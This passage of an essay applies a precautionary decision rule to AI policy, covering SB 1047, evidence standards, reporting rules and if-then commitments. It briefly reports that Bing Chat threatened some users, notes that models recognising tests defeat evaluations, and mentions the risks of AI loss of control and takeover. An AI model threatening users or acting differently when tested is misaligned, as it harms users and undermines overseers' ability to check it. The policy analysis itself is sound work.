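In the invented river town, the critics could estimate by year 18 that the solvent would cause 25 extra cancers if harm was proportional to dose. If preventing each cancer is worth $10 million, the loss would be $250 million. If switching to a clean reservoir costs $20 million, the threshold for switching is an 8% chance that the critics are right (20 ÷ 250). The town should switch unless it is more than 92% sure that the dose in the river is harmless, as the managers claim.

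A precaution that prevents only part of the loss needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. If half the cancers were already developing, the switch could save only $125 million, and the threshold would be 16%.

The rule explains why different institutions ask for different amounts of evidence. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously.

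### What waiting costs

The simple rule leaves out a third choice, which is to wait for better evidence. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, would do $100 billion of damage and would cost $5 billion to prevent. Research will settle the question in five years. Under the simple rule, people should act now, since 10% is above the 5% threshold. But if they could still prevent all the damage after those five years, waiting would be much cheaper. They would have only a 10% chance of spending the $5 billion, an average cost of $0.5 billion.

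The answer changes if delay makes some of the damage unavoidable. Suppose $50 billion of damage would be certain to follow by the time the research was finished, if the danger was real. Waiting would then cost an average of $5.5 billion (10% of $55 billion), slightly more than acting now. If *D* is the damage that delay makes unavoidable, acting at once is better when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

The threshold here is about 9%. If *D* is zero, the threshold is 100%, so there is no reason to act before the research is done.

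Latency and irreversibility both make *D* larger. With latency, people go on being exposed for years before the first cases appear. With irreversibility, the harm can't be undone once it is found. Nobody could remove CFCs from the stratosphere, which is one reason it made sense to sign the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A real loss of control over AI would be the extreme case of irreversibility.

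Precautions can be irreversible too. If a government closes an industry, the country may lose the skills to restart it. This is a reason to favour temporary measures. The European Environment Agency quotes an EU food law and a World Trade Organization agreement that allow provisional restrictions when the evidence is incomplete. It also quotes a 1998 ruling on mad cow disease, in which the EU's highest court held that authorities may act before the "reality and seriousness" of a risk are fully apparent.

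### Does the rule reward the most frightening story?

A bigger loss lowers the threshold, so anyone can strengthen the case for a precaution by imagining a worse disaster. Suppose a crank says that a new $1 billion telescope will provoke aliens into killing all 8 billion people on Earth. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. Under the rule, the telescope should be cancelled if the crank has more than a 1 in 80 million chance of being right, and nobody can judge probabilities that small. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the money.

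One reply is that baseless stories cancel out. The telescope might just as easily help people avoid hostile aliens, and no evidence favours one story over the other. When there is some evidence for a danger, the opposite story is not equally well supported. It therefore makes sense to require "plausible indications" of a risk before applying the rule, as the International Court of Justice does.

Price accepts that the objection is generally reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that such estimates are not meaningful, since there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Price responds that Challenger's engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that choosing to do nothing also depends on some view of the odds.

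The engineers had damaged O-rings to examine, whereas warnings based on untried mechanisms have a poor record. That record is a good reason to discount experts' figures, but even a large discount leaves a risk worth attention. If Christiano's 10% is a hundred times too high, the true figure is 0.1%. Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. The discounted figure is 10,000 times that limit.

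The rule is harder to accept when the measures are expensive. At $10 million per life, a 0.1% chance of losing everyone would justify spending up to $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Few people would agree to spend that much based on a contested estimate. The calculation is more useful for comparing measures, because that requires asking how much each would reduce the risk.

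### Precautions carry risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid everything, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Delaying a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down nuclear power stations and burned more coal and gas. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

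Critics of AI regulation similarly argue that slowing AI down could delay medical discoveries, and that strict rules in one country could give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

The risks that a precaution creates belong in the calculation as part of its cost. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, so it is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%. If the precaution also has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, its average cost rises to $3 billion and the threshold to 3%. Under the European Environment Agency's definition of the precautionary principle, decision-makers must consider the pros and cons of both action and inaction. Sunstein's objection is therefore strong against a rule based on only one danger, but much weaker against one based on comparing dangers. Sunstein also supports special precautions against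 catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people take the costs of those precautions into account.

### The argument about evidence in AI policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom wrote that rules had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both, along with others who want regulation to wait for demonstrated harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the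 danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, took a more moderate position in a 2024 article. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which doesn't rule out milder policies on weaker evidence.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules may aim at the wrong target. SB 1047 would have identified dangerous models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Within months of the veto, companies were making large gains by giving models more computing power to work on each answer, as Bommasani and colleagues describe in their 2025 report for California. A threshold based only on training compute would miss those gains. The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures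 that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report does not recommend a particular answer.

Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Easily measured harms also attract more research than subtle or unprecedented ones, so a policy based only on existing evidence will tend to neglect the latter.

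People who oppose waiting also argue that industries have demanded proof in order to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". This is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't make the request wrong. For example, people who asked for more evidence about coffee and pancreatic cancer were right.

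Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a model. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

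The precaution rule supports this distinction. Reporting is much less burdensome than a ban, so a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify it. It can also reveal a danger sooner, which reduces the damage done while people wait. Two objections are that the paperwork is still a burden and that it may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. The first answer is less convincing for small companies, which have made no such promises, though most of them do not build the largest models.

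Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their report, which Newsom requested after the veto. They argue that modelling, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases count as evidence alongside observed harm, and that oil and tobacco companies knew about dangers long before the public did. They recommend public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release, but also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also calls for more transparency and reporting from leading developers.

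Reporting produces evidence but does not settle how to act on it. One proposal is to decide in advance through an "if-then commitment", in which a company or government agrees to adopt specified protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, defended this approach during the debate over SB 1047, arguing that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on the response, because the protections take effect only if the ability appears.

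Companies have already acted without proof of harm. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The concern was that the model might help people with basic technical training make weapons. Based on the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, such safeguards may have prevented little harm at that stage, but customers could still use the model.

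If-then commitments depend on tests that can detect the dangerous ability, and detecting it is harder when models recognise the tests. A company that sets its own threshold can also raise it when a competitor gets ahead.

### What would trigger action under the law?

The main current laws apply before harm has been measured. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose duties on developers of very large models, mainly based on the computing power used in training, and both require reports of serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand safeguards if its own evaluation of a model gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern.

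Three bills before the US Congress would go further, though none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, so laboratory evidence could be enough to justify action. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but this liability would usually apply only after harm had occurred. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which is half of the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover.
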